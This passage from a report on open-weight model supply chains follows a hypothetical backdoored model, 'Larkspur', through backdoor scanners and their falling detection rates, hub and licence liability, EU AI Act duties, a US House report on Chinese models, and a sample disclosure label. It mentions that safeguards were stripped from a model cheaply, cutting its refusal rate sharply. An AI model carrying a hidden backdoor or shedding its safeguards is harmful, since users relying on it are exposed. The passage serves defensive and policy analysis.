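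False assurance may be the most serious danger. Suppose half of all users run a check that catches half of backdoors, which protects 25% of users. A hub then introduces a badge based on a scanner that catches 90%, and users stop checking. More users are protected until attackers adapt. If detection then falls to 11.7%, as it did in one test of DFBScanner, fewer users are protected than before the badge.

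### Contracts and EU law

Contracts leave much of the risk with users. Hubs' terms commonly make uploaders responsible for what they upload, but this does little to protect users when the uploader is fraudulent and anonymous. Hugging Face's scans trigger warnings but don't automatically remove uploads. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, provides the work "as is", without a warranty. A redistributor may add its own warranty and charge for it, but if Larkspur did so, it would be insuring against a backdoor whose probability it can't measure.

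Licences can also forbid harmful uses, but these terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the provider. This is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the duties cover only the modification, so the modifier would have to document the changes and any new training data.

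If the redistributor does not know how much compute went into the original model, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that presents a systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the cost estimate above, cleaning Larkspur took 4.2 × 10¹⁷ training operations, about 80,000 times less than the lower limit. By this test, cleaning a model practically never makes a redistributor its provider.

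Larkspur's uploader almost certainly stayed below the limit too. The base model's developer may have to publish a summary of its training data, and an open-source licence doesn't remove that duty. According to the European Commission, developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. But the redistributor knows least about the fine-tuning data, which these rules don't require the uploader to disclose.

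The Commission can enforce the rules against providers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Commission's guidance on modifications isn't legally binding, and it covers only the AI Act. A redistributor that falls below the limit could still be liable under other laws, or for false claims about its own product.

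### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

In the United States, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have proposed assigning responsibility partly by country of origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report on November 20 with the House select committee on China. In it, the chairs warn that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They compare this dependence to the use of Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

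Some of these models do much the same job as Larkspur. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs them on servers in the United States, which the committees say greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Hosting the models there doesn't protect against a backdoor, which works wherever the model runs.

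According to the report described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year. The report also states that undoing the developer's safeguards on a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

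The chairs' 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). IANS says the bill of materials would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The federal ban would allow narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny.

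A ban needs no scanner, but companies that already use the models would pay to replace them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could switch away from most others almost immediately. Knowing a model's origin is also a poor substitute for checking the model. If Larkspur's base were Qwen, the ban would keep it out of federal work, but would not stop the same fraud in a fine-tune of an American model.

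A model's origin may be hard to establish. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherited from them. A bill of materials from an honest vendor would tell a defender which trusted base to look for. A fraudster could still falsify it, so someone would have to check the named base against the weights.

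### An honest label

A redistributor that cleans a model should tell users what it did and what it couldn't check. Under Apache 2.0 it must at least mark the files it changed. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much training data a developer filtered and how much compute this took, which makes it hard to compare results. A label for Larkspur, with invented test results, could look like this:

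| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Origin | "An account with no history uploaded this model. We give the hash of the original file. We have not seen the training data." |
| Base model | "The weights match the base named on the model card. We got our copy from its developer." |
| Files | "We copied the weights into a new safetensors file, deleted all custom code and replaced the chat template." |
| Hidden data | "In the 16-bit file, we overwrote the lowest three bits of every weight. Those bits contain nothing from the uploader. Higher bits might." |
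| Backdoors | "We used the purification method and settings listed here. We do not know whether the model had a backdoor or whether one remains." |
| Tests | "In 10,000 customer conversations, the model never sent anyone to an unknown address." |
| Quality | "It answered 91% of our ordinary test questions correctly before cleaning and 90% after." |
| Formats | "We tested the 16-bit file and one 4-bit file, whose hashes we give. We tested no other format." |
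| Fine-tuning | "Our tests covered training on up to 8,000 ordinary conversations. Test the model again after any other training." |
| Contact | "We signed this label on the date shown. Report problems to this address, and check it for warnings." |

The label should avoid words such as "safe" and "backdoor-free". If it reports that the model passed a scan, it should also give the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates and say whether anyone has tested the scanner against attackers who know how it works. "Passed Microsoft's scanner" means little to a shop owner who doesn't know what the scanner tends to miss.

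The redistributor should sign the label together with the model's hash, so that nobody can attach it to a different file. A shop that fine-tunes Larkspur can keep the label as a record of its starting point but needs a new one for its own version. The redistributor can't recall copies already downloaded, but if it later learns about the order number, it can post a warning at the contact address, which users' software could check each time it loads the model.
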